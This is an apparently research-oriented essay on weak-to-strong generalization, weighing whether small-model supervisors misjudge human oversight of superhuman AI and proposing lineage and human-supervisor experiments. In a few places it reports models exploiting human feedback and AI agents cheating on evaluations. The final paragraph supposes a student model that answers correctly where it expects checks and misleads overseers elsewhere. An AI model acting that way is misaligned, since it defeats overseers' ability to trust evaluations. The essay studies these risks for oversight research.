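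Networks with the same type of architecture shared more mistakes on average than networks of different types. But the highest overlap score on the line drawings, 0.793, came from two networks of different types, with 18 and 121 layers. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that training a network on a different set of pictures reduced overlap more than changing its architecture did. So in vision, people differ from networks much more than network families differ from each other, and shared training data seems to matter more than shared design.

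Later work confirms the gap but suggests that it depends on how a model learns. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalyzed results for 52 networks and found that people's mistakes still overlap more with other people's than with networks', although the data could not reliably rank individual networks. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested models that learned to generate pictures instead of only labeling them. On pictures with conflicting shape and texture, their mistakes resembled people's more than other networks'. Language models also learn to generate data, and they train mostly on text that people wrote. Results from older image classifiers may therefore overstate how much a language model's mistakes differ from a person's.

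*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) also found this gap on a task where networks outperform people. People reading values from charts made errors three to four times as large as the networks' errors, and the networks were more consistent with each other than with people.

The gap is smaller on language tasks. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compared people with AI agents on 500 questions about a collection of 800 PDF documents. People and Google's Gemini 3 Pro used the same search tool, and each answered about 82% of the questions correctly. Their error consistency was 0.24, compared with about 0.43 for pairs of models with similar accuracy. If each got 85 questions wrong, a person and Gemini would miss about 31 of the same questions, and two models would miss about 45 of the same questions. Chance alone would produce an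 overlap of about 14.

The choice of questions may explain part of this difference. The benchmark's designers reserved a fifth of the test for questions that no model could answer at the time, which adds failures that models share. Still, Shi and colleagues found the same difference of 0.19 on tasks such as spotting deception.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a larger contrast in forecasting. On 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77, while earlier research that Spiro cites put the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. But these figures may not be comparable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Two forecasters who gave every event a 40% chance would have perfectly correlated errors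 only because the outcomes are the same for both.

In the earlier example, a supervisor with 70% accuracy teaches a student whose ceiling is 85%. With a model supervisor, an error consistency of 0.43 corresponds to 122 shared mistakes in 1,000 questions. With a human supervisor, an error consistency of 0.24 corresponds to 88. If training resolved 70% of conflicts correctly in both cases, PGR would be 0.77 with the model supervisor and 0.86 with the human one. At the rates that Goel and colleagues measured, the difference would be about 0.01. The comparisons therefore support the argument that same-family experiments understate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI, but the effect could be too small to matter.

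The human advantage could also be smaller when the student is far more accurate than its supervisors. None of these studies compares a very strong model's overlap with a person to its overlap with a small model as accurate as that person, which is the comparison a weak-to-strong experiment needs.

### Slips and shared mistakes

How much human mistakes harm a student model depends on how many are individual slips, such as misreadings, and how many are false beliefs that most people share.

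The human mistakes in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* look mostly like misreadings. One person, asked which pants a company's dress code prohibits, listed the ones it allows. Another gave the second-largest penalty in a legal case instead of the largest. A third, asked to name an act on water that Pennsylvania introduced, took "act" to mean a deed and answered that the state had opened a bridge. On 64% of the questions that Gemini got right and people got wrong, the people had found the right page but drawn the wrong answer from it. People's accuracy rose to 99.4% when the researchers gave them the right pages from the start.

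Such mistakes follow no obvious rule, so they would do little harm to a student model. This favors the view that experiments with small models understate what people could achieve. But people could answer nearly all of these questions once they had the right page, whereas a person checking a superhuman model's code might see every line and still not know whether it is safe.

Comparing people with each other gives a rough idea of how much of their error is shared. Suppose people are wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions and their error consistency is 0.33, as it was for the pictures with conflicting shape and texture. A second person would then be wrong on about 53% of the questions the first got wrong, compared with 30% if their mistakes were unrelated. If difficulty varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a common statistical assumption, a majority vote among a very large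 group would still be wrong on about 24% of all the questions.

A student that learned only the majority opinion would therefore score 76%. If its ceiling were 85%, its PGR would be 0.4, even though it had only corrected individual slips. To recover the other nine points, it would have to disagree with most people. A human-label experiment could produce a respectable PGR without showing that the student can overcome a common human misconception. The example is only illustrative, since people glancing at altered pictures may share more or fewer mistakes than people supervising AI.

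### How well models predict people

If imitation saliency is a real problem, strong models should be good at predicting the mistakes people share. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, tested this with 3,202 four-option multiple-choice questions in subjects such as biology, mathematics and physics. At least 50 students had answered each question, and they were right 60.5% of the time on average. The researchers compared the students' answers with those of Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

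The models tended to give higher probability to wrong options that more students had chosen, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.37 for the larger models. When the smallest Qwen model was wrong, it picked the students' most common wrong answer 51.6% of the time, compared with 59.3% for the largest. Picking among the three wrong options at random would give 33.3%.

The increase with size is hard to interpret because the small model made 1,781 mistakes and the large one made only 435, presumably on harder questions. The answer format also matters. When the models scored the text of each option separately instead of choosing a letter, the largest Qwen model picked the most common wrong answer only 42.6% of the time.

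These results offer some support for imitation saliency. The models had picked up common misconceptions without being trained to imitate students, and training on human labels could make them better at predicting such mistakes. But the study measures which wrong answer people choose. On yes-or-no questions, a student model would have to predict which questions people get wrong, which could be easier or harder.

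The small models also resembled students almost as much as the large ones did. Some of a small model's mistakes may therefore be human misconceptions that it learned from text. If so, replacing a small model with a human supervisor would change less than either argument assumes.

*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) studied how well language models predict people's answers to survey questions and their responses in experiments. A language model's average response correlated with the average human response at 0.774 on 133 items and at 0.69 on another 49. However, giving a model richer descriptions of individual people did not make it predict those individuals faithfully.

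If people's mistakes behave like their survey answers, this pattern is unfavorable for human oversight. A model could predict the mistakes that people share, and averaging many people's judgments would not remove them. Averaging would remove only the individual mistakes that the model can't predict.

One fine-tuned model's predictions had a correlation of 0.905 with average human responses on the studies in its training data, but only 0.496 on studies it had not seen. Similarly, copying human mistakes lowers a student's score on new questions only if the student can predict the mistakes humans would make on them. Predicting mistakes is probably easier in most weak-to-strong experiments than predicting responses in a completely new study, because the experiments test students on the same type of question they trained on. But superhuman models may do new kinds of work on which human mistakes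 are harder to predict.

Spiro suggests that models inherit human biases from their training data. Before ChatGPT's release, the biases of human forecasters and language models had a correlation of 0.87 across five subject categories. But with only five categories, this could be chance, and the correlation was −0.28 for questions resolved after the release.

These studies make imitation saliency plausible, but they examined only how well models predict people. To find out whether human mistakes are easier to learn than those of an equally accurate small model, researchers would have to train the same strong model to predict each kind and compare the results on new questions.

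### Chess models that surpass their players

A model trained to imitate people can sometimes outperform them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to continue records of human games from the chess website Lichess. The training games for each model came only from players rated up to a maximum of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then estimated the models' ratings from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

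The models that had learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at a low "temperature", a setting at which a model nearly always plays the move it assigns the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their mathematical setting, a model that chooses each move as often as the players it learned from can't outperform the best of them. Choosing the most likely move works like a majority vote among the players, which can outperform the best player.

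Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position, and the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that always plays the most common move will get the position right every time. But if all 60% make the same mistake, the model will make it every time and do worse than the average player.

Lowering the temperature of the model trained on players rated up to 1000 raised the share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, mostly because of large improvements in a few positions. This is what one would expect if weak players usually play reasonably but blunder at different moments.

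The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a player rated 1500 compared with one rated 2000. Consistent with this, players' moves in common positions varied less when the rating limit was higher.

The chess results support the argument that, if human supervisors make different mistakes, weak-to-strong experiments understate how well they could oversee superhuman AI. Most of these experiments use a single small model as supervisor, so they miss the benefit of collecting labels from many people. But in chess that benefit had disappeared by a rating of 1500, far below the best human players. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

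PGR does not apply here, because the models learned chess only from these human games and had no stronger ability to elicit. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "skill denoising" from "skill selection" and "skill generalization", and the chess models are mainly an example of denoising. Overseeing superhuman AI would require the student to use knowledge that none of its supervisors has, and a majority vote among people cannot supply that knowledge.

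### Strong models trained on human labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues, whose work on unsupervised elicitation included the task of guessing an author's gender, also trained larger models on human preferences. Their Llama models learned to judge which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. Each training example had a label from one person, and the correct answer for each test example was the majority opinion of four. The researchers compared this with training on labels from GPT-4o and on labels that the Llama models generated for themselves. The table gives accuracy after training, including results from three other tasks:

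| Source of labels | Chat preferences | Common misconceptions | School mathematics | Author's gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65.5% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 65.2% | 81.9% | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Student's own | 68.0% | 90.9% | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct labels | – | 92.0% | 78.1% | 80.5% |

The student model reached almost the same accuracy on chat preferences whether it was trained on human labels or GPT-4o's. This nearly direct comparison of human and model supervisors doesn't settle the question, because the researchers did not match the labels for accuracy, and GPT-4o was neither a weak supervisor nor from the student's family. PGR also cannot be calculated without a score for a student trained on correct preference labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that human preference data may limit GPT-4o's own ability to judge responses, in which case its labels could have some of the same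 flaws as people's.

The student's own labels worked better than the human labels, which mildly supports the view that human labels elicit less of a student's ability than a related model's labels would. However, the test measures agreement with the majority of human raters, so it cannot show whether a student has learned a bias that most raters share. If most raters prefer confident writing, for example, the test counts that preference as correct.

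In a further test, Wen and colleagues matched the accuracy of the labels by taking a correct set and changing some at random until it was only as accurate as the model's own labels. The model did substantially worse with these labels as examples in the prompt than with its own. The researchers suspect that the model's own labels fit its understanding of the task better. In the 2023 experiments, by contrast, random mistakes were often easier to overcome than a small model's mistakes.

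This result supports the idea that labels can be easier to learn from when they come from a closely related model. But it is an extreme case, because the supervisor and student were the same model. The wrong labels then tend to be on questions the student would get wrong anyway, so they may do little additional harm. The result doesn't show that labels from a much smaller model in the same family would be equally useful.

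Wen and colleagues also trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one using a reward model trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production and the other using a reward model trained on labels that Claude generated. The two scored about the same on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were of higher quality.

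This result also mildly supports the view that these experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI, since even production-quality human labels were no better on average than the model's own. But a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus graded both assistants and may have favored answers that matched its own preferences. The experiment also lacked a small-model supervisor for comparison.

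None of these experiments directly compares human and model supervisors. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human games but used no model supervisor, and the studies of human and model errors did not train a student on both kinds of label.

### People and models as graders

In reinforcement learning, the supervisor grades the student's own answers, and a supervisor from the same family may be too lenient. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without seeing the right answers, whether other models' answers to difficult questions were correct. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge.

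Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. When the same questions were multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B answered 41% correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 51% correctly. If people are less likely to overlook a model family's mistakes than a grader from that family is, experiments that use such a grader could understate how useful human grading would be.

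Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned to exploit flaws in human feedback. This supports the argument that experiments with fixed labels overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI, although small models may be even easier to exploit as graders.

### Correct labels on easy chess puzzles

People could also label only problems easy enough for them to judge, get nearly all of them right, and rely on the student to apply what it learned to harder ones. Burns and colleagues call this "easy-to-hard generalization" and tested it with chess puzzles.

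Lichess rates each puzzle's difficulty by treating every attempt as a game between the puzzle and a human player. The rating rises when people fail and falls when they succeed, so it measures how hard the puzzle is for people. Burns and colleagues trained models from the GPT-4 series on correct answers to easy puzzles, varying the maximum rating from 800 to 1300. They then tested the models on puzzles of all ratings, and separately on puzzles rated 2000 or higher.

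Fine-tuning on correct answers to easy puzzles improved the models' average performance, even when no training puzzle was rated above 800. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, the models did about as well as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

The labels were correct, so neither error overlap nor copied mistakes can explain this failure. It suggests another way standard weak-to-strong experiments could overstate people's ability to oversee superhuman AI. The small supervisor in those experiments labels both easy and hard questions, and gets some of the hard ones right. People who could judge only easy work would provide no direct information about the hard cases. The comparison is less clear if people also label hard problems and get some right.

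The puzzle ratings are also imperfect. They reflect the difficulty of a whole sequence of moves, but the models had to find only the first. Puzzles that people find easy can also be hard for a model, and vice versa.

Burns and colleagues got more encouraging results on language tasks, but they didn't use human measures of difficulty. In one test, they called an example easy if even small models in the series could reliably get it right. Large models trained on easy examples often did well, although adding harder examples usually helped. In another test, they asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and used its answers to rate each question's difficulty. Preliminary results from training on only the easiest 30% or 50% of examples were very good.

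The experiment used GPT-4's difficulty ratings in place of human ones, and they were a questionable substitute. They matched human ratings reasonably well on mathematics problems, but did not agree well with other measures of difficulty on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context may have made them easier for small models. Burns and colleagues also warn that noisy ratings could have put some hard questions in the easy set, which would make the results look better than they should.

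The test that used human difficulty gave the discouraging result, while those that used models' performance or judgment gave encouraging ones. This fits the view that experiments using models in place of people are too optimistic. But PGR in chess was also close to zero with the smallest supervisors, so the difference may come from the task.

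## Experiments that could settle the direction of the bias

Two experiments could supply the comparisons that existing studies lack. A lineage test would change one thing that the supervisor and student share, such as their training text, and measure whether the student's gains rise or fall. A human-supervisor test would compare human supervisors to small models of the same accuracy. The lineage test would cost less because researchers have already released most of the models it needs, but only the human-supervisor test could show directly whether current experiments overstate or understate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI.

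### The lineage test

Data order is the easiest factor to isolate. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs to each of the five smallest Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters). Each run has its own random seed, which sets the starting weights and the data order. The suite includes a shuffled dataset for each seed, so a 160-million-parameter supervisor and a 410-million-parameter student can have the same data order or different ones. Ten supervisors and ten students make 100 pairs, 10 of which share an order. Two of the 410-million-parameter students had sudden jumps in their training loss and unusual accuracy. Excluding them leaves 80 pairs, 8 of which share an order.

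Starting weights are harder to test, because models of different sizes cannot share them. Researchers would have to use two models of the same size and make the supervisor weaker by taking it from early in its pretraining. A half-trained supervisor could be better than the finished model, because at every size in the suite below 410 million parameters, accuracy fell at some point between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The suite has 160-million-parameter models with the same starting weights and different data orders. It was also meant to have models with the same data order and different starting weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that their starting weights did not differ, and uses two retrained replacements.

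For training text, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, released 1,050 models, covering 25 collections of text, 14 sizes up to one billion parameters and three seeds. Some of these collections produce better models than others, so comparing one related pair with one unrelated pair would be misleading. A crossed design avoids this by having two supervisors each teach two students. Here are some invented PGRs for models trained on two of the collections, C4 and Dolma:

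| | C4 student | Dolma student |
|---|---|---|
| C4 supervisor | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Dolma supervisor | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The C4 supervisor does much better with the unrelated Dolma student, but mainly because that student is easier to teach. PGR averages 0.50 for the pairs that share a collection and 0.55 for the others, so sharing lowers PGR by 0.05.

Magnusson and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of Dolma and another collection, DCLM-Baseline, with 25%, 50% or 75% of the text from DCLM-Baseline. If sharing text lowers PGR, a DCLM-Baseline student should gain less as its supervisor's share of DCLM-Baseline rises, and a Dolma student should gain more. Opposite trends would be hard to explain by the quality of the text.

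Several of the 25 *DataDecide* collections come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, so models trained on "different" text may still have been trained on many of the same pages. Isolating the effect of architecture would require new training runs. The Pythia models were trained on a collection called the Pile, which is not one of the 25, so switching from a Pythia supervisor to a *DataDecide* one changes both the architecture and the text.

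The *PolyPythias* models are also small, and without fine-tuning, all of them did no better than guessing on four of the eight tasks that van der Wal and colleagues tried. Easy science questions are a better choice. On these, models of the same size that differed only in seed had a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the seed alone therefore changes many answers, so researchers would need to compare the effect of different training text with this baseline.

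### The human-supervisor test

Burns and colleagues proposed third-grade children (about eight or nine years old) as supervisors. Children have an advantage over other human supervisors because they are far less capable than the student model and adults can reliably grade the results.

Children may be a poor substitute for adults in testing imitation saliency, which is how easily a strong model learns to copy its supervisor's mistakes. Adults wrote most of the text that language models train on, so a model probably represents adult misconceptions better than those of an eight-year-old. Adults' mistakes might therefore be easy to copy even if children's are hard. This makes adults without expertise in the subject the more informative supervisors, though children would be a useful additional group.

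The student should be a large open model with a small relative. Copies of it would learn from three sets of labels for the same questions:

- labels from non-expert adults
- labels from a small model in the student's family
- labels from a small model by another developer

Adding a second student from that other developer would make this a crossed design too, because each small model would be related to only one of the students. The same human labels can train both students, so the second requires no extra labeling.

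People's accuracy is hard to adjust, so researchers should collect the human labels first and then stop fine-tuning each small model when it is as accurate as those labels. Adding random mistakes to a better model's labels would be easier, but it would spoil the comparison because the student could remove this noise, as the linear probes did. For example, flipping 10% of the labels from a supervisor with 75% accuracy lowers their accuracy to 70%, but a student that removed the noise would in effect still have a supervisor with 75% accuracy.

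The human and model labels must also have the same format. Most people would give a yes or no instead of a probability, so researchers should either round the models' probabilities to a yes or no or ask people to state their confidence.

The questions need answers that don't depend on the opinions of people like the raters. Science questions checked by experts would qualify, as would code with reliable tests. New questions would reduce pretraining leakage. Judging which of two blog posts was written by a man would add a task where the student surpasses people, although it may have seen the posts in pretraining.

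People would have to label the test questions as well as the training questions, because otherwise researchers could not tell which human mistakes the student had copied. With 4,000 of each, that comes to 8,000 labels. Shi and colleagues collected more than four times as many judgments, so the scale is realistic. The raters would have to work without AI assistance, since the labels of a rater who consults a chatbot are partly the model's.

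### What to measure and what each argument predicts

Student accuracy and PGR show which supervisor is better, but not why. Error overlap and imitability would help explain the difference.

Researchers should use error consistency to measure the overlap between the supervisor and the fully elicited student. Goel and colleagues instead measured overlap before training the student.

Researchers can measure imitability by counting how many more of the supervisor's mistakes the student makes than a copy of the student trained on correct labels does. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 600 of 2,000 test questions. The copy trained on correct labels makes 150 of the same mistakes, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels makes 270. The supervisor's labels therefore added 120 mistakes, 20% of the supervisor's total. This count depends on the training method, because the confidence loss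 makes students copy the supervisor less. A second measure would be useful, such as how well another copy of the student can learn to predict which questions the supervisor gets wrong.

In Li and Cai's linear models, the overlap between supervisors' errors barely constrains the student's error, even when we know exactly how those supervisors' errors relate to each other. If a supervisor's error is 0.30 and the ceiling's is 0.02, the student's error could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.32, depending on how much of the supervisor's error the student can represent.

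The table shows what to expect when people replace the student's small relative as supervisor:

| | Current experiments understate | Current experiments overstate | Both effects are real and cancel | Neither effect matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error overlap | Lower with people | Could go either way | Lower with people | Same |
| Imitability | Same, or slightly higher with people | Higher with people | Higher with people | Same |
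| Student accuracy | Higher with people | Lower with people | Same | Same |
| PGR | Higher with people | Lower with people | Same | Same |

The small model from another developer helps explain any difference in PGR between human supervisors and the small model from the same family. If its PGR is close to the humans' and far from the same-family model's, the shared family is probably responsible. If both small models give about the same PGR and humans give a different one, the difference comes from using a model as the supervisor, regardless of who developed it.

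The last two columns have the same accuracy and PGR, so an experiment that recorded only those measures could not distinguish between them. The distinction matters because overlap has less effect as students improve, while copying can still eliminate the gain. A difference of zero with today's students could therefore become a large disadvantage for human supervisors of a much stronger student. Researchers could test for this by repeating the experiment with students of several sizes and with a training method that limits copying. If overlap and copying had been canceling out, students with human supervisors should outperform the others once copying is limited.

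### How many questions it would take

Each accuracy score comes from a limited number of test questions, so it is partly a matter of luck. The standard error, which measures the typical size of this luck, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

for a student with accuracy p on n questions. At 75% accuracy on 2,000 questions, it is about 1 percentage point. PGR divides this by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. With a gap of 15 points, the standard error of PGR is about 0.065, even if the other two scores are known exactly. Including the noise in those scores raises it to about 0.08 for a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 85%.

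Suppose researchers want to detect a PGR difference of 0.1 between human and model supervision, which is 1.5 points of accuracy with this gap. A common standard is that the difference should be at least two standard errors, so its standard error must be no more than 0.75 points. If each student answers a separate set of questions, the number of questions per student is:

n = 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.0075² ≈ 6,700

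Even then, a true difference of 0.1 would pass the two-standard-error threshold only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to be below the true one as above it. Raising that to 80% would take around 13,000 questions.

Giving both students the same questions means the test needs far fewer of them, because only questions that exactly one student gets right affect the difference. If the students differ on 11% of questions, as the two fine-tuned copies that Goel and colleagues compared did, about 2,000 questions are enough to meet the two-standard-error standard. If they differ on 20%, the test needs about 3,600.

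A smaller gap between the supervisor and the ceiling also means the experiment needs more questions. If the ceiling were only 5 points above the supervisor, a PGR difference of 0.1 would be half a point of accuracy, and the version with separate questions would need 60,000 per student. Researchers should therefore choose tasks on which the student could be far better than its supervisor.

Adding more questions does not reduce the variation between training runs. Magnusson and colleagues trained their one-billion-parameter models three times on each collection of text, and the standard deviation in accuracy was as high as 2 points for some collections. With a 15-point gap, 2 points is 0.13 in PGR, which is more than the difference the researchers hope to find. If students varied this much, the researchers would need about 15 training runs for each kind of supervisor. Fine-tuning the same pretrained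 student repeatedly will probably produce less variation. If the standard deviation were 1 point, four runs for each kind of supervisor would be enough.

Comparing many supervisors at once, as the lineage test does, requires fewer extra correct labels than one might expect. In simulations by Li and Cai, it took 175 correct labels to tell reliably whether each of two unrelated supervisors would help its student, and 749 for 256 supervisors. These numbers come from simple linear models, so only the slow growth is likely to hold for other models.

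The lower overlap between human and model mistakes would raise PGR by only about 0.01 at the rates Goel and colleagues measured. Detecting an effect that small would take a hundred times as many questions as detecting a difference of 0.1. If the human-supervisor test finds no difference, it can rule out a large effect but not one of this size.

### Mistakes that could produce a false result

A small difference in the supervisors' accuracy can be mistaken for an effect of their origins. Suppose two students both score 77.5% and have a ceiling of 85%. If one supervisor scored 70% and the other 71%, the PGRs are 0.50 and 0.46, although the students did equally well. Papers should therefore report the students' accuracy alongside PGR.

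PGR is even less reliable when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling is small. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) reports a student that scored about 3.5 points below its supervisor. The ceiling was only 1.6 points above the supervisor, so PGR was −2.18. With a 15-point gap, the same shortfall would have given a PGR of −0.23.

Combining several people's answers would also distort the comparison. If three people each have 70% accuracy and make unrelated mistakes, their majority answer is right 78% of the time. Using a small model with 78% accuracy would not fully correct for this, because a majority vote changes the kinds of mistakes as well as their number. Jeon and colleagues found that averaging the labels of three supervisors, instead of using one, raised average PGR from 0.02 to 0.10 on three image tasks.

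Using one person's label for each question is better, but the training set still contains many people's labels. The student can average out one rater's habits, whereas a single small model's habits affect every label. A fairer comparison would divide the questions among several small models trained with different seeds. Jeon and colleagues used such models to represent a group of human annotators, but acknowledged that different seeds may not capture human diversity. Researchers could check this by measuring whether the models share mistakes with each other more often than the raters do.

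Researchers can also bias the result by consulting the correct answers during development. In the 2023 experiments, using those answers to decide when to stop training raised PGR by up to 0.15, more than the difference of 0.1 that the human-supervisor test is meant to detect. Applying the same stopping rule to every student would not remove the bias, because the rule helps most when a student would otherwise go on to copy many mistakes. It could therefore hide the harm we would expect from human labels if current experiments overstate how well humans could oversee superhuman AI.

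Researchers should choose the stopping rule before they see any results, and the rule should use only the supervisor's labels. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times, but held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions stopped their AI agents from cheating only when the cap was very strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the finished method on entirely new datasets.

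### Unfamiliar questions

Jeon and colleagues compare people who must judge unfamiliar work to a radiologist who is used to one kind of scanner and misreads images from another. To test this problem, they trained supervisors on one kind of data and had them label another kind (a distribution shift).

In one experiment, AlexNet learned to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labeled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption for a DINO student. For 11 of the 19, the student did worse than AlexNet. Jeon and colleagues then used three datasets with natural shifts: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from different times. The table compares plain training on these datasets with plain training on ordinary ImageNet photographs:

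| | ImageNet, no shift | Average of the three shifted datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (AlexNet) | 54.9% | 45.6% |
| Student trained on AlexNet's labels | 66.8% | 46.8% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 74.5% | 81.2% |
| PGR | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The two columns differ in their tasks as well as in the shift. The corrupted photographs are better evidence because the task stayed the same.

The failure did not occur in every case. When a small Qwen model learned to judge helpfulness and then labeled responses for harmlessness, PGR was 0.22, compared with 0.23 when it had learned to judge harmlessness itself. But the helpfulness version had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden some of the drop in PGR caused by the change of task.

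These results suggest running the human-supervisor test twice, once on familiar questions and once on unfamiliar ones. In the second run, people and small models would both practice on one kind of question and then label another. Their accuracy might match on the first kind but not on the second, so researchers would have to match it again. This could be difficult, because in the image experiments, supervisors that differed only in their random seed varied much more in accuracy on images unlike their training data.

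The version with unfamiliar questions could also reverse the result. If people adapt to new questions better than small models do, experiments that use small models as supervisors would understate what people could achieve on unfamiliar work. But if people fall back on simple rules, such as trusting confident writing, the strong model could copy their mistakes more easily, and the experiments would overstate what people could achieve.

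Using several supervisors may reduce the damage. Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, first trains the student on examples where all the supervisors agree, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. With three supervisors, it raised average PGR on the shifted image datasets to 0.16. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without using any correct labels. Testing it on human labels would show whether it can also identify the most reliable people, or whether it favors those whose mistakes are easiest for the student to predict.

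### What a clean result would leave open

Even a large, careful experiment would use questions whose answers somebody can check, and today's models surpass people on only some tasks. Nobody has reliable answers for some of the tasks that matter most for oversight, and human mistakes on those tasks could be more systematic than on science questions.

The gap between the experiment and its eventual use may be smaller than the word "superhuman" suggests. Burns and colleagues describe a plan to align the first model that can do alignment research, then use it to help align stronger ones. They suggest this might require bridging a gap of about 10,000 times in effective computation, which is less than the largest gap in their experiments, but they caution that assumptions like this one may be wrong.

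The proposed tests also use fixed labels, so they would not show how well the trained student works as a reward model. A student trained by people might be as accurate as one trained by a small model, but easier or harder for another model to exploit. Researchers could test this by training a new model to earn high scores from each student, then checking the new model's answers against the correct ones.

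A student might also behave differently when it knows that people are supervising it. Burns and colleagues assume that a freshly pretrained model has no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive its supervisors. If that assumption is wrong, a student could answer correctly wherever it expected developers to check and mislead them elsewhere. Such a student could achieve a high PGR with any supervisor, because every question in these experiments has a known answer.
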